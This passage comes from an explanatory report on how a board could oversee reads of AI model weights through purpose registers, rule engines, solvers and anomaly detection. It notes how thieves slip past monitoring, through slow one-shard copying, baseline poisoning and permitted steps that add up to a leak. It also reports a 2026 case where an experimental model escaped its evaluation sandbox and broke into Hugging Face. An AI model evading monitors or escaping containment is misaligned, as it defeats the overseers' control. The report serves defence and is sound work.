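To test whether the templates accepted too many accesses, they also mixed the real log with an equally long fake one that paired employees and patients at random. With groups of a sensible size, more than 90 percent of the first-time accesses that the templates explained were real. When all employees were in a single group, the templates explained more of the real accesses but also more of the fake ones.

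This is good evidence that recorded reasons can account for most of a huge log, but weaker evidence that they catch misuse, because people who snoop don't pick patients at random. If an employee looked up a neighbour on their own ward, the group would explain the lookup, and if they looked again, the first lookup would explain the second.

The method should work better for machines in one respect, because a scheduler launches and records every restart. One record can therefore explain thousands of reads, and no one has to guess which employees work together. However, the template for repeat accesses would be useless, because a training program reads weights repeatedly and so would an intruder using its identity.

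The company would also have to explain a much larger share of the reads. If 6 percent of the reads in the running example had no explanation, people would have to examine about 458,000. To get that down to 1,000, the company would have to explain 99.987 percent. That seems achievable for restarts, which are repetitive and well recorded, but much less so for research.

### Shared identities and broad purposes

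At Google, several jobs may run under the same service identity. If a company let its evaluation jobs use run07-trainer, their reads would carry the same name as the restarts, and the owner of run 07 would have to answer for work they knew nothing about.

Giving each job its own identity, the obvious fix, would multiply the entries in the register. If 300 researchers each started ten experiments a week, the register would grow by 3,000 entries a week. At five minutes each, approving them properly would take 250 hours, or more than six people working full time. The approvers would probably skim, or somebody would create one entry called "model research" that covered everything.

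In the extreme case, which Byun and Li include as an example, the data allow the purpose at the top of the tree and prohibit nothing, so every possible access complies. A register full of such entries would look perfect to a board because it would account for 100 percent of accesses and produce no exceptions.

The company could detect this by adapting the fake log from the hospital study. It could pair service identities with checkpoints at random, without touching any real weights, and count how many pairs the register would allow. If the register would allow half of them, the purposes are too broad to mean much. Directors would learn more from this number than from the share of real accesses explained, which a company can raise just by writing vaguer entries.

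### Old approvals and stolen credentials

An expiry date limits how long an approval can outlast the reason for it, but the approval may still be active after a run ends early or its owner leaves the company. The EU's Code of Practice allows six months between checks, more than three times the length of the 54-day run. Google's recheck is daily, but it notifies the owner of a job that no longer complies and doesn't necessarily stop the job.

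*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking, each time an approval is used, that it is still current in the same record that governs people acting for the organisation. For weights, this would mean consulting the register before releasing a decryption key. One lookup per restart would add little overhead, but one per shard would add 16,384 lookups each time the job restarts. An outage of the register could also stop training.

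Even a recent approval may cover work that should have stopped. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a saved result can remain after its owner loses access to the source. A machine that has loaded the weights keeps them in memory after the approval expires, so the company has to shut down the job as well as close the entry.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen one works, but they do little against an intruder who stays on the machine. The helper program keeps renewing the credential for the real trainer, and the intruder can steal each new one. Stealing the central server's signing key would be worse, because the thief could issue credentials in any name. In a similar attack on Microsoft in 2023, intruders used a stolen signing key to make their access look valid. A purpose register alone can't detect such access, since every read would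 carry the right name and fit the right purpose.

### AI agents that start jobs for someone

Reviewing an ordinary program's code is useful because the program does what its code tells it to. An AI agent works out its own steps, and two runs of the same agent may do quite different things. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, makes this point about SPIFFE. A SPIFFE identity confirms what a program is, which may be enough for ordinary software, but an agent's behaviour matters too.

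Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent to find out why a model has become worse at arithmetic. The agent starts a job to evaluate checkpoint 412, then hands part of the problem to a second agent, which fine-tunes the checkpoint to see what changes. The researcher approved an investigation and may not know about the fine-tuning.

The log might not help. South reports that systems often record an agent's actions as the user's own. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a common cause: people share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own accounts. In the example, the register would list the researcher as the person who read the weights.

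Existing standards already allow a better record. An "on-behalf-of" token names both the user and the agent, so the log can include both. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a fuller credential that identifies the agent, the user and the task, and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. The user signs it after a biometric check. This credential is close to a register entry, and a company could probably generate one from the other. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) likewise argues that a delegation should define the purposes for which an agent may act, as well as whom it acts for.

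The second agent is harder to deal with. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every system in a chain of agents verify which human started the chain. Some designs that Zhou and Zhang survey use credentials that an agent can narrow but never widen when it passes them on. If the first agent's credential covered only evaluation, the second agent couldn't use it for fine-tuning.

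Somebody still has to choose the limits before it is clear what the agent will need. In February, a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), listed as an open question how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. If the limits are tight, the agent keeps stopping for permission, and NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. Loose limits make the purpose as vague as "model research".

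The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project, run by NIST's NCCoE centre, has published a summary of the responses and is still collecting comments (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

An AI company doesn't have to wait for an internet-wide standard. South finds that existing methods work well when one organisation controls all the systems involved and the agent works while its user is present. A company controls its own training cluster, but an agent that runs experiments overnight works without its user present. The company could require every job that reads weights to carry the name of the person whose request led to it, and have the scheduler refuse jobs without one. Directors could then ask how many jobs the scheduler refused, and how many reads came from jobs that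 agents started.

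## The case for testing every access against written rules

The register entry for run07-trainer names a checkpoint, a set of machines and an expiry date, so it is almost a rule already. If engineers write it in a form that software can evaluate, a machine can test each of the 7.6 million reads against it. People would then review only the rules and the exceptions, which are accesses that somebody allowed outside the ordinary rules or that no rule explains. The board would oversee both.

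Software can test every access against written rules, even when there are millions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, tests every request to its services against its customers' access rules. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, reports a load of more than a billion requests per second. At that rate, testing all 54 days of reads would take less than a hundredth of a second.

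### Policy as code

Programmers often write access rules into a program's ordinary code. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) object that such rules are easy to get wrong and that changing one means changing the program. An auditor also has to read the program to find out who can do what.

Policy as code puts the rules in separate files, in a language designed for writing rules. The program sends each request to a rule engine. The engine looks up the relevant facts, such as which machines belong to run 07, and decides whether any rule allows the request. It returns its decision with the names of the rules that determined it, and the company can store both next to the log line.

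One such language is Cedar, which AWS developed and released as open source. Another is Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source rule engine. In tests by Cedar's own developers, Cedar decided requests 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. The developers also left general loops out of Cedar, which makes it possible to prove properties of the rules written in it.

### One rule and three requests

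This invented rule, written in Cedar, covers restarts of run 07:

```
permit (
  principal == Service::"run07-trainer",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource
) when {
  resource in principal.latestCheckpoint &&
  principal.restarting &&
  context.machine in principal.machines &&
  context.now < datetime("2026-12-12")
};
```

In plain English, run07-trainer may read a shard if the shard belongs to the latest checkpoint, the run is restarting, the request comes from one of the run's machines, and the date is no later than 11 December. The scheduler supplies the facts about the run.

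| | Ordinary restart | Wrong machine | Scheduler outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Read shard 9311 from node 1163 | Read shard 9311 from node 2045 | Read shard 9311 from node 1163 |
| Facts | Run restarting; node belongs to it | Run restarting; node doesn't belong to it | No current record of a restart |
| Decision | Allowed | Refused | Refused, then allowed by emergency override |
| Record kept | The restart rule | No rule allowed it | The emergency rule, a reason, two names and an end time |

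The engine refuses the second request because no rule permits it. Cedar refuses requests by default, so the company doesn't have to foresee every improper one. The company can also write "forbid" rules, which override any permission.

AWS's engine separates explicit refusals, where a rule forbids the request, from implicit ones, where no rule allows it. A reviewer would want separate counts, because a burst of implicit refusals may only mean that somebody changed a job and forgot to update its rule, while an explicit refusal means that a program tried something the company had forbidden.

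According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar's engine ignores any rule that produces an error. Ignoring a faulty permission is safe because the engine then refuses the request, but ignoring a faulty prohibition may let through a request the rule was meant to block. Cedar's validator catches most such errors before a rule goes live, and the engine reports the others with its decision, so the company can count them.

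### Blocking a read or testing it afterwards

A company can apply the rule before storage releases the data, or check the log against it later. Only the first can prevent a theft. But if the rule blocks access by mistake, or the engine that applies it goes down, 16,384 GPUs sit idle.

Testing accesses afterwards can't interrupt training, and it can use facts that didn't exist at the time of the read, such as the repair record for a failed GPU. It also works well with blocking. The company could block reads based on identity, machine and checkpoint, then test the next day whether each restart had a recorded cause.

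The combination helps most with emergency access. In the third request, the restart is real but the scheduler can't confirm it. An engineer opens an override, a colleague approves it, and all 16,384 GPUs reload the weights under that one exception. Once the scheduler's records are back, software can check those reads against the ordinary rule. If they all pass, the exception needs little more attention, and if five came from machines outside the run, a person can investigate those five.

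A company can also test a draft rule before enforcing it, by recording what the rule would have refused. AWS did something similar when it replaced its rule engine. Throughout 2023, it ran the new engine alongside the old one, first on 0.1 percent of sampled requests and eventually on all of them. It took eight versions before the two engines' results matched on all of a quadrillion (10¹⁵) samples.

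Trial mode carries a risk for access rules that AWS didn't face. Engineers will tend to loosen a draft until it refuses nothing in the existing log. If the log already contains five bad reads from node 2045, a rule tuned this way will permit them.

### Requests that nobody has made yet

A test of the log covers only requests that somebody made. Suppose another rule lets any program in the research group read any checkpoint more than 90 days old. No checkpoint of run 07 gets that old during the 54-day run, so the log contains no such read. The rule starts to expose the run's checkpoints 36 days after training ends, and a reviewer of the log would notice the problem only after somebody had used the rule to read one.

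A solver can find the problem in advance. Solvers are programs that work out whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. The company translates its rules into a logical formula and adds a property that should hold, for example that only programs on a certain list can read run 07. The solver then searches for a program *p*, a checkpoint *m* and a time *t* that meet three conditions:

- The rules allow *p* to read *m* at time *t*.
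- *m* belongs to run 07.
- *p* is not on the list.

Here the solver would find a match, such as a research program called notebook-22 reading checkpoint 1 in January. This is a counterexample, a request that the rules allow and the property forbids. The engineers might respond by adding a "forbid" rule that blocks everyone not on the list from run 07. If the solver then finds that no request meets all three conditions, it has proved the property for every possible request.

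A solver does this without trying requests one at a time. A person can tell from the conditions that no number is both below 3 and above 5, and the solver works in much the same way on far longer lists of conditions.

### What Amazon has proved

Zelkova applies this method to the rules that AWS customers write. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues introduced it in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, and *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that it runs a billion times a day. Zelkova's method is sound, so if it finds no forbidden request, there is none. It isn't complete, so it can raise false alarms.

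Zelkova examines one set of rules at a time, but access often depends on several. In *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) describe a storage rule that trusts another account, whose own rules pass the permission on to a role called Ace. The storage rule never mentions Ace, so anyone checking it alone would wrongly conclude that Ace can't read the data. They built a tool that models how the rules combine. It agreed with the real engine on all of roughly 1,500 test cases, and the tests exposed two gaps in AWS's public documentation.

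Cutler and colleagues proved, among other things, that in Cedar a prohibition always overrides a permission and a request fails unless some rule permits it. They proved this for a mathematical model of Cedar, which the developers compare with the working software by running both on random inputs. This testing has uncovered nearly two dozen bugs.

Torlak then proved that five kinds of analysis give neither false alarms nor false reassurance, provided the solver is correct. One checks whether a set of rules refuses everything. Another checks whether one set allows everything that a second set allows. A demonstration tool built on these analyses took seconds to check each of eight sample applications and found possible mistakes in three.

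Chakarov and colleagues proved that the AWS engine's source code does what a written specification requires, but they couldn't prove that the specification was the right one. The team had already proved 52 statements about the specification when trial runs in 2023 revealed cases where it didn't reflect subtleties of the old engine.

### "Can anyone outside this list read our strongest model?"

These tools can answer a director's question about the strongest AI model with a yes or no. Inside Amazon, a security tool regularly uses Barnett and colleagues' model to find every identity that the combined rules allow to reach certain highly sensitive customer data. The model's median response time is 182 milliseconds. Stedi, a software company, also built its own system to prove that its staff can't reach customer data (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023, *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access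 Control Policy Verification*).

An AI company's board might receive the list, the answer and the dates on which the answer was different. Directors would learn much more from "No today, but yes for six hours on 12 November" than from "no".

The answer depends on how somebody has defined each word in the question. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) write in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* that Zelkova can check whether rules make data "public", partly by testing whether they allow access from more than a certain number of internet addresses. Somebody had to choose that number, just as somebody has to decide whether "our strongest model" includes earlier checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and rounded copies.

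"Read" is hard to define because an engineer who can't read the weights directly may still be able to start a job as run07-trainer, which can. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* notes that checking for this sort of route, known as privilege escalation, often means analysing how resources in different services relate to one another. The directors therefore also need to ask whether anyone outside the list can act as somebody on it.

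Emergency access also complicates the answer. The "forbid" rule for run 07 would block overrides too, unless the company exempts them. If it exempts them and any engineer can obtain one, the accurate answer is "yes, with a colleague's approval".

A proof also covers only the rules included in it. It doesn't cover a copy of the weights on a server that never checks requests with the engine, or a copy in another company's cloud, which uses a different system of rules. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) found that researchers had covered AWS's tools well but given Microsoft's Azure little dedicated attention.

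### Rules that allow far too much

Like purposes, rules can be too broad, and research on cloud software suggests that they often are. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) compared the permissions of 789 applications on AWS with what their code needed. They found that 47.7 percent had more permissions than they needed. The average application had about 419 permissions and needed between one and two. Nearly one in five had unnecessary permissions that an intruder could use to gain more.

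Much of the excess came from wildcards, which grant every action that fits a pattern. A wildcard for Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, allows all 106 of its actions. Applications had 3.6 times the permissions they needed when programmers wrote a separate rule for each function, and 96 times when all the functions shared one rule.

These were public projects on GitHub, and an AI company with a security team probably does better. But the pattern also appears outside AWS. *KubeCap* (2026) looked at 83 open-source projects for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across clusters of machines. Only 20 took the precaution of removing all of a program's special system privileges and adding back the ones it needs.

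In *IAM Policy Autopilot* (2026), Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues at Amazon report a similar problem with the ready-made rules AWS offers its customers. They write that developers attach broad rules and put off narrowing them "indefinitely". In ten test applications, even the best selection of ready-made rules allowed, on average, 51 times as many actions as the application needed. The researchers' own tool, which drafts rules from a program's source code, cut that ratio to between 2.2 and 4.4, depending on the programming language. A method like this should suit a training program, whose code changes slowly, better than research code that people rewrite every day.

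A solver can show that a rule breaks a stated property, but it can't show that 417 permissions are unnecessary if no property covers them.

### Changes that make misuse legal

In December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read stored files to a ready-made rule for its support service. AWS had meant the service to see only descriptions of the files. Yeboah-Duako and Datta cite this as an example of how hard it is to track changes to such rules. If a support program had read a customer's files, any test of the log against the new rule would have passed it.

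An insider could do the same on purpose. If somebody changed "one of the run's own machines" to "any machine in the cluster" on day 20, reads from node 2045 would comply from then on.

The usual safeguard is to have a second person approve each change, and a solver can make that review much easier. The solver compares the old and new rules and searches for a request that only the new ones allow. For the change on day 20, it would return a read from a machine outside the run, which is easier to judge than an edited line of code. Amazon has a tool that checks proposed changes to its organisation-wide rules in this way. It looks for new accesses that nobody should have and needed accesses that the change would block.

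This also gives directors something short to read. If engineers made 30 rule changes during the run and the solver found that 26 allowed nothing new, the board could ask about the other four. The company could also check the logged reads against the rules as they stood on day 19. Any read that only the later version permits deserves a closer look.

But access can widen without a rule change. Cutler and colleagues describe a to-do list application in which a user shares a list with a team of interns. Every intern can then read it, even though no rule has changed. Similarly, if somebody added node 2045 to the scheduler's list of machines for run 07, the refused request would succeed. The company therefore has to review changes to the facts as carefully as changes to the rules, and the scheduler's facts change whenever a machine fails.

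### Exceptions that outlast their reason

People open exceptions under pressure and have little reason to close them. A company that opens five a week and closes four will have 52 open after a year, each allowing access that the ordinary rules would not permit.

The simplest remedy is an expiry date inside the rule, like the one in the example for run 07. After that date, the engine refuses requests without anyone having to remember to end the permission. But an owner who extends a 30-day exception every month has a permanent permission that never looks more than 30 days old, so the company should count its age from the first approval.

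A report to the board could then look like this (the figures are invented):

| Age since first approval | Open exceptions | Reads under them in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 4 | 65,536 |
| 8 to 30 days | 6 | 210 |
| 31 to 90 days | 11 | 40 |
| Over 90 days | 31 | 0 |

The first row contains four full restarts of 16,384 reads each, which software can check against the ordinary rule, so it is less alarming than it looks. Nobody has used the 31 oldest exceptions for a month, so the company could probably close them without disrupting anything. Directors might learn most by asking about the third row, where somebody is still relying on 11 temporary permissions for a small number of reads.

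### Harm within the rules

Rules specify which operations a program may perform. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on detecting intruders in Kubernetes, contrasts such rules with records of what programs did and in what context, because an intruder can abuse a valid permission.

A solver can also miss a composition attack, in which permitted steps add up to a leak. Suppose an evaluation program may read the weights and also write to a folder that the whole research group can open. The solver would correctly report that the group can't read the weights from storage, even if the program had copied them into the folder. To catch this, the company would have to verify where information can flow. Work on this is at an early stage in at least some fields. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) found no earlier paper that had verified such properties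 for the cloud rules governing internet-connected devices.

The rule for run 07 would also allow an intruder using the trainer's identity to add one extra read to each of five restarts, provided the requests came from one of the run's own machines. Engineers could add a limit of one shard per GPU per restart, but Cedar evaluates each request separately, without a record of earlier ones, so another system would have to count the reads and give Cedar the total. Without such a limit, the report for the 54 days would correctly show that software had tested all 7.6 million reads and found no exceptions, despite the intruder's five reads.

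## The case for reporting unusual activity

An intruder using the trainer's identity can stay within its permitted purposes and follow every rule, yet still behave differently from the trainer. Many security teams therefore look for activity that is unusual for each identity. A board could read a short account of that activity, called an anomaly summary.

Reporting unusual activity is a conventional idea, and NIST's catalogue of security controls for US government systems already includes most of it. Under control AU-6, an organisation reviews its logs for inappropriate or unusual activity and reports the findings. Under AU-7, it uses software that reduces logs to usable reports without altering the original records. The hard part is defining "unusual", which AU-6 leaves to each organisation.

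### What is usual for run07-trainer

The software first learns a baseline, a statistical description of what an identity normally does. The invented baseline below uses four kinds of measurement.

| Measurement | Usual pattern | What would stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 16,390 reads per restart, give or take 8 | 16,593 reads |
| Destination | Machines that have been in the run for days | A machine that joined yesterday |
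| Timing | All reads within four minutes of a restart | A read 41 minutes after one |
| Similar jobs | About as many restarts as other runs of this size | Twice as many |

The average volume is slightly above 16,384 because some GPUs retry after a network error. The "8" is the standard deviation, which measures how far restarts typically stray from the average. The 203 extra reads needed to copy Llama 3 405B in one restart would be 25 standard deviations above the average. One extra read is only an eighth of a standard deviation, so the board could never detect it from volume alone.

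The hour at which data is copied can matter as much as the amount. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems, with 200 employees, 35 types of log and about 415,000 events a day. The simulated attacks included theft of model weights. At first, every method that kept false alarms to a manageable number missed bulk copying that left traces in only one log. Canale then added baselines of normal activity for each identity, database table and hour of the day, which caught 29 of 39 such thefts with no extra false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms about nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 surges in copying between sites. The detection rate of 29 in 39 is probably higher than it would be for new attacks, because Canale designed the baselines after seeing which thefts had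 been missed.

### From odd reads to a case

One oddity proves little, so the software combines several. Each has a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1, and Canale updates an identity's risk score with this formula:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − *w*)

Suppose a late read has a weight of 0.5, and coming from a newly added machine has a weight of 0.4. Neither reaches Canale's alert threshold of 0.7 alone, but together they give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, which meets it.

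The more often a signal fires, the less weight it gets. A signal with a score of *s* that fires *f* times a day has a weight of *s* / (1 + *f*/10). For example, a signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if it fires once a day but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times.

Canale compared methods by the share of attacks they found while raising no more than ten false alarms a day. Baselines alone found 7 percent. Combining baselines with rules, using the weights above, found 49 percent. Tuning the rules and letting risk spread between linked identities, such as an engineer and a job they started, raised the figure to 71 percent.

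The software then groups the alerts about one identity into a case, and a person or a language model summarises it. A summary for the trainer might look like this:

> At 03:53 on 14 November, run07-trainer node 1163 read shard 9311 for the second time, 41 minutes after restart 288. No other read in the run came so late after a restart. The node joined the run on 13 November. The run's owner has not yet explained the read.

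A director could follow this and ask a sensible question about it. The difficulty is how many other summaries would be competing for attention.

### 763 false alarms around five real ones

Suppose a medical test is 99 percent accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because healthy people greatly outnumber sick ones. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Axelsson applied the same arithmetic to computer logs in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

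In the running example, five of the 7,634,944 reads are illegitimate. If the software raises a false alarm on one legitimate read in 10,000, the results for the 54 days are:

7,634,939 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 763 false alarms

5 ÷ (5 + 763) ≈ 0.65 percent of alarms are real

That assumes the software catches all five bad reads. A more sensitive detector couldn't catch more than five, so the only way to make each alarm more likely to be real is to reduce false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1.5 million.

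Axelsson's example was a small office whose computers produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be real. If the false-alarm rate were one in 1,000, about 2 percent would be real. In the running example, bad reads are about 30 times rarer than intrusion records were in Axelsson's.

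The same arithmetic makes the absence of an alarm look more reassuring than it should. A company could truthfully tell its board that more than 99.9999 percent of the reads that raised no alarm were legitimate, even if its software had missed all five illegitimate reads.

### Scoring restarts instead of reads

Counting alarms by restart achieves little if the software flags a restart whenever any of its reads raises an alarm. There are only 466 restarts, but each involves 16,384 reads. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 reads, an innocent restart produces 1.6 false alarms on average. If these fall at random, the software would flag 81 percent of innocent restarts.

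Scoring the restart as a whole works better. The software checks the total number of reads, how long they took, where the data went and whether a failure record explains the restart. The table is based on the assumption that the five bad reads fell in five different restarts.

| What the software scores | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 54 days | Share of alarms that are real, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
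| Each read | 1 in 10,000 | 763 | 0.65% |
| Each restart, flagged if any read raises an alarm | 81 in 100 | 371 | 1.3% |
| Each restart as a whole | 1 in 100 | 5 | 52% |

A false-alarm rate of one in 100 restarts produces far fewer false alarms than a rate of one in 10,000 accesses, because there are so few restarts to score. A company that reports a false-alarm rate to its board therefore needs to say whether it is per restart or per access.

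The 52 percent in the last row depends on the score identifying a restart with one extra read among 16,384. A score based mainly on volume would miss that restart, though it would easily catch someone copying the whole model in one restart. That may be acceptable if the concern is theft, since five shards don't make a working model, but the five bad reads could still go unnoticed.

### How the State Department noticed a stolen key

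The 2023 attack on Microsoft is a good test of this approach because the intruders' credentials looked genuine. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents.

Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558, and the CSRB links them to the Chinese government. They had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had planned to retire in March 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw meant that it worked for organisations' email too. The group could use it to issue itself tokens for almost any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The group got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. When the CSRB finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key.

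The US State Department noticed the intrusion first. Its security staff had written a custom alert, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", that used a log of access to individual mail items. They had also recorded how each application normally interacted with mailboxes so that their rules could detect deviations. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June could have passed for normal, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June, a month after the first known access. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails.

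The mail-access log came only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it was a victim. Microsoft first said the access began on 21 June, but later logs showed that it began on 6 June. Microsoft could switch on the extra logging for Commerce but couldn't supply older records, because it had never collected them. The British victims lacked the log as well, so the UK's cyber security agency couldn't verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

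Having the log wasn't enough either. The CSRB heard that few organisations analysed it in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to.

This is strong evidence that behaviour can expose an intruder whose credentials look valid, but detection may be too slow to prevent a theft. At an egress limit of 1 megabit per second, an alarm after a month would come in time to stop the theft of a full copy of Llama 3 405B, which would take 75 days, but not of a smaller copy with rounded weights, which would take 19. Directors therefore need to compare the company's detection time with the time a theft would take under its egress limit.

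### Language models that sort the alerts

Companies are starting to use language models to decide which alerts people should see. *CORTEX* (2025), for example, divides the work among several AI agents and reports substantially fewer false positives than with a single agent.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 135 alerts, some real and some false, and on 25 deeper investigations with 229 questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both from 2025, did much better than older models, especially on complex tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement.

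Canale tested newer models, including Google's Gemini 4, and counted the attacks missed because a model dismissed every alert about them. Before a model sorted the alerts, the system detected 39 attacks and raised 32.7 false alarms a day. Gemini 4 cut the false alarms to 3.3 a day but missed 12 of the 39 attacks. A smaller Gemini model cut false alarms to 2.7 a day but missed 17 attacks.

If the same rates applied to the running example, false alarms would fall from 763 to about 76, and real ones from five to about three. An analyst would have a tenth of the work, and about 4 percent of the alarms would be real instead of 0.65 percent, but nobody would review the two bad reads that no longer raised alarms.

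Canale's remedy was to limit which alerts the model can close. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to people, and the model can close the others only if it reports at least 90 percent confidence that they are harmless. Canale also improved the detection software that feeds the model. In three simulated two-day periods, this system detected 127 of 209 attacks. People would have received 102 of these regardless of the model's output, and Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25. In three further periods, it dismissed four of 23.

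Canale left some types of attack out when tuning the rules, and the system found only 14 of 81 attacks of those types, compared with 113 of 128 of the familiar ones. This is worrying because anomaly detection is supposed to help most with attacks that nobody foresaw.

The second result comes from a real log of 58 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its 1.05 billion events include staged attacks by a red team (security staff who play the attackers). Canale's baselines flagged unfamiliar combinations of user and machine 32,000 times a day. Even with an allowance of 100 false alarms a day, only one alert found the red team. Training programs behave much more regularly than people, so unusual activity should be easier to detect in a log of restarts. Researchers' access would probably look more like the Los Alamos log.

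### Hugging Face's unreadable logs

A language model can't help investigate a breach if it won't process the evidence. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes a 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, an experimental model escaped its test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and its security team then tried to analyse the logs with commercial models.

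The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained attack code and malicious commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The team instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download and run.

A plain weight-access log might not trigger such filters, since each line contains only names, times and sizes, but a case file that includes an intruder's commands could. An AI company can run its own models without the filters, but it should test those models on real attack logs before it needs them. Otherwise, the models might stop producing summaries during the kind of incident a board would want to hear about.

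### Anthropic's plan to have "eyes on everything"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives more detail on the company's plan to keep central records and have AI systems search them. The records would cover "all critical AI-development activities". The AI systems would look for threats from intruders and from insiders, both human and AI, and for training that departs from the company's published principles for its models. The policy lists the plan among its measures for a time when AI can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic also promises to publish the status of this work and any noteworthy findings, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

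In October, Anthropic still listed the plan as an unfinished goal in its safety roadmap. The policy describes roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. The public roadmap doesn't specify whether an automated read of one shard counts as a "critical activity". If such reads count, the AI systems doing the analysis will face the full base-rate problem, but if they don't, the central records may not contain the five bad reads.

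Decoys might avoid much of the problem. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to use decoys, including fake model weights, alongside manual monitoring of access to weights with recurring automated detection. No legitimate job needs to read a decoy, so almost any read of one deserves an investigation. Microsoft had a similar advantage after it revoked the stolen key in 2023. Its own systems no longer used the key, so anyone still trying to sign tokens with it had to be an intruder.

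Decoys catch people who are looking around, but an intruder with the trainer's identity may already know which checkpoint is real and never touch the fake one.

### Theft at one shard a day

A patient thief could copy one shard a day. Suppose each read produces a signal with a weight of 0.3. In Canale's system, risk halves every six hours, so only a sixteenth of it remains a day later. The thief's score would settle at about 0.31, well below the alert threshold of 0.7.

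If risk halved only once a week, the score would pass 0.7 on the fifth day. But risk from unusual, harmless activity would accumulate too. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

A separate running total that never decays would probably work better. For each checkpoint, the company could count how much data anyone has read beyond what restarts explain. A theft of 203 shards would show up in that total, however slowly the thief copied them.

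Slowly stealing a checkpoint is also difficult during training. Copying all 203 shards at one a day takes almost seven months, but the trainer soon moves on to newer checkpoints, and the rule for run 07 allows reads of only the latest one. Finished models are more exposed because their weights stay the same for months and many machines have good reasons to read them.

### Baselines learned from an intruder

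Axelsson also notes that an attacker may teach an anomaly detection system to accept bad behaviour as normal. If an intruder is already active when the software learns the baseline, the intruder's reads become part of it. An intruder who arrives later can increase the number of reads gradually, so that the baseline adjusts to include them.

Comparing similar jobs makes it harder for an intruder to shift the baseline, because the intruder would have to distort the records of every run in the group. The company can also keep an old baseline and check each new version against it. If late reads never happened in September but were normal by November, someone should explain the change before the software accepts it.

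A fixed baseline goes out of date as the work changes, which adds false alarms. In Canale's simulation, a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday together raised false alarms modestly, from 30 to 35 a day. AI research may change faster than the simulated work did.

### Analysts who stop believing the alarms

The 763 false alarms in the running example come to about 14 a day. At 20 minutes each, one analyst could investigate a day's alarms in less than five hours. The analyst would find a real case every 11 days on average, if the software caught all five.

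Axelsson doubted that anyone could stay alert under such conditions. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would no longer trust an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. In the example, more than 99 percent of alarms are false. Reported rates for real security teams vary widely. *CORTEX* cites research in which false positives approached 99 percent of alerts, and industry reports that put them at 40 to 45 percent.

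The State Department's staff followed up an alert even though it had raised false alarms before. They may have taken it seriously partly because they had designed it themselves, based on three years' experience of odd mailbox access. An analyst who receives 14 alerts a day from software that someone else configured has less reason to take each one seriously.

One remedy is to limit daily alerts and show analysts only the activity with the highest scores. This protects their attention but can hide a decline in detection. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger and kept the limit at ten false alarms a day, one of the better systems went from finding 62 percent of attacks to finding 32 percent. A board that saw only the number of alerts would not notice the decline.

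### Summaries that leave out the 41 minutes

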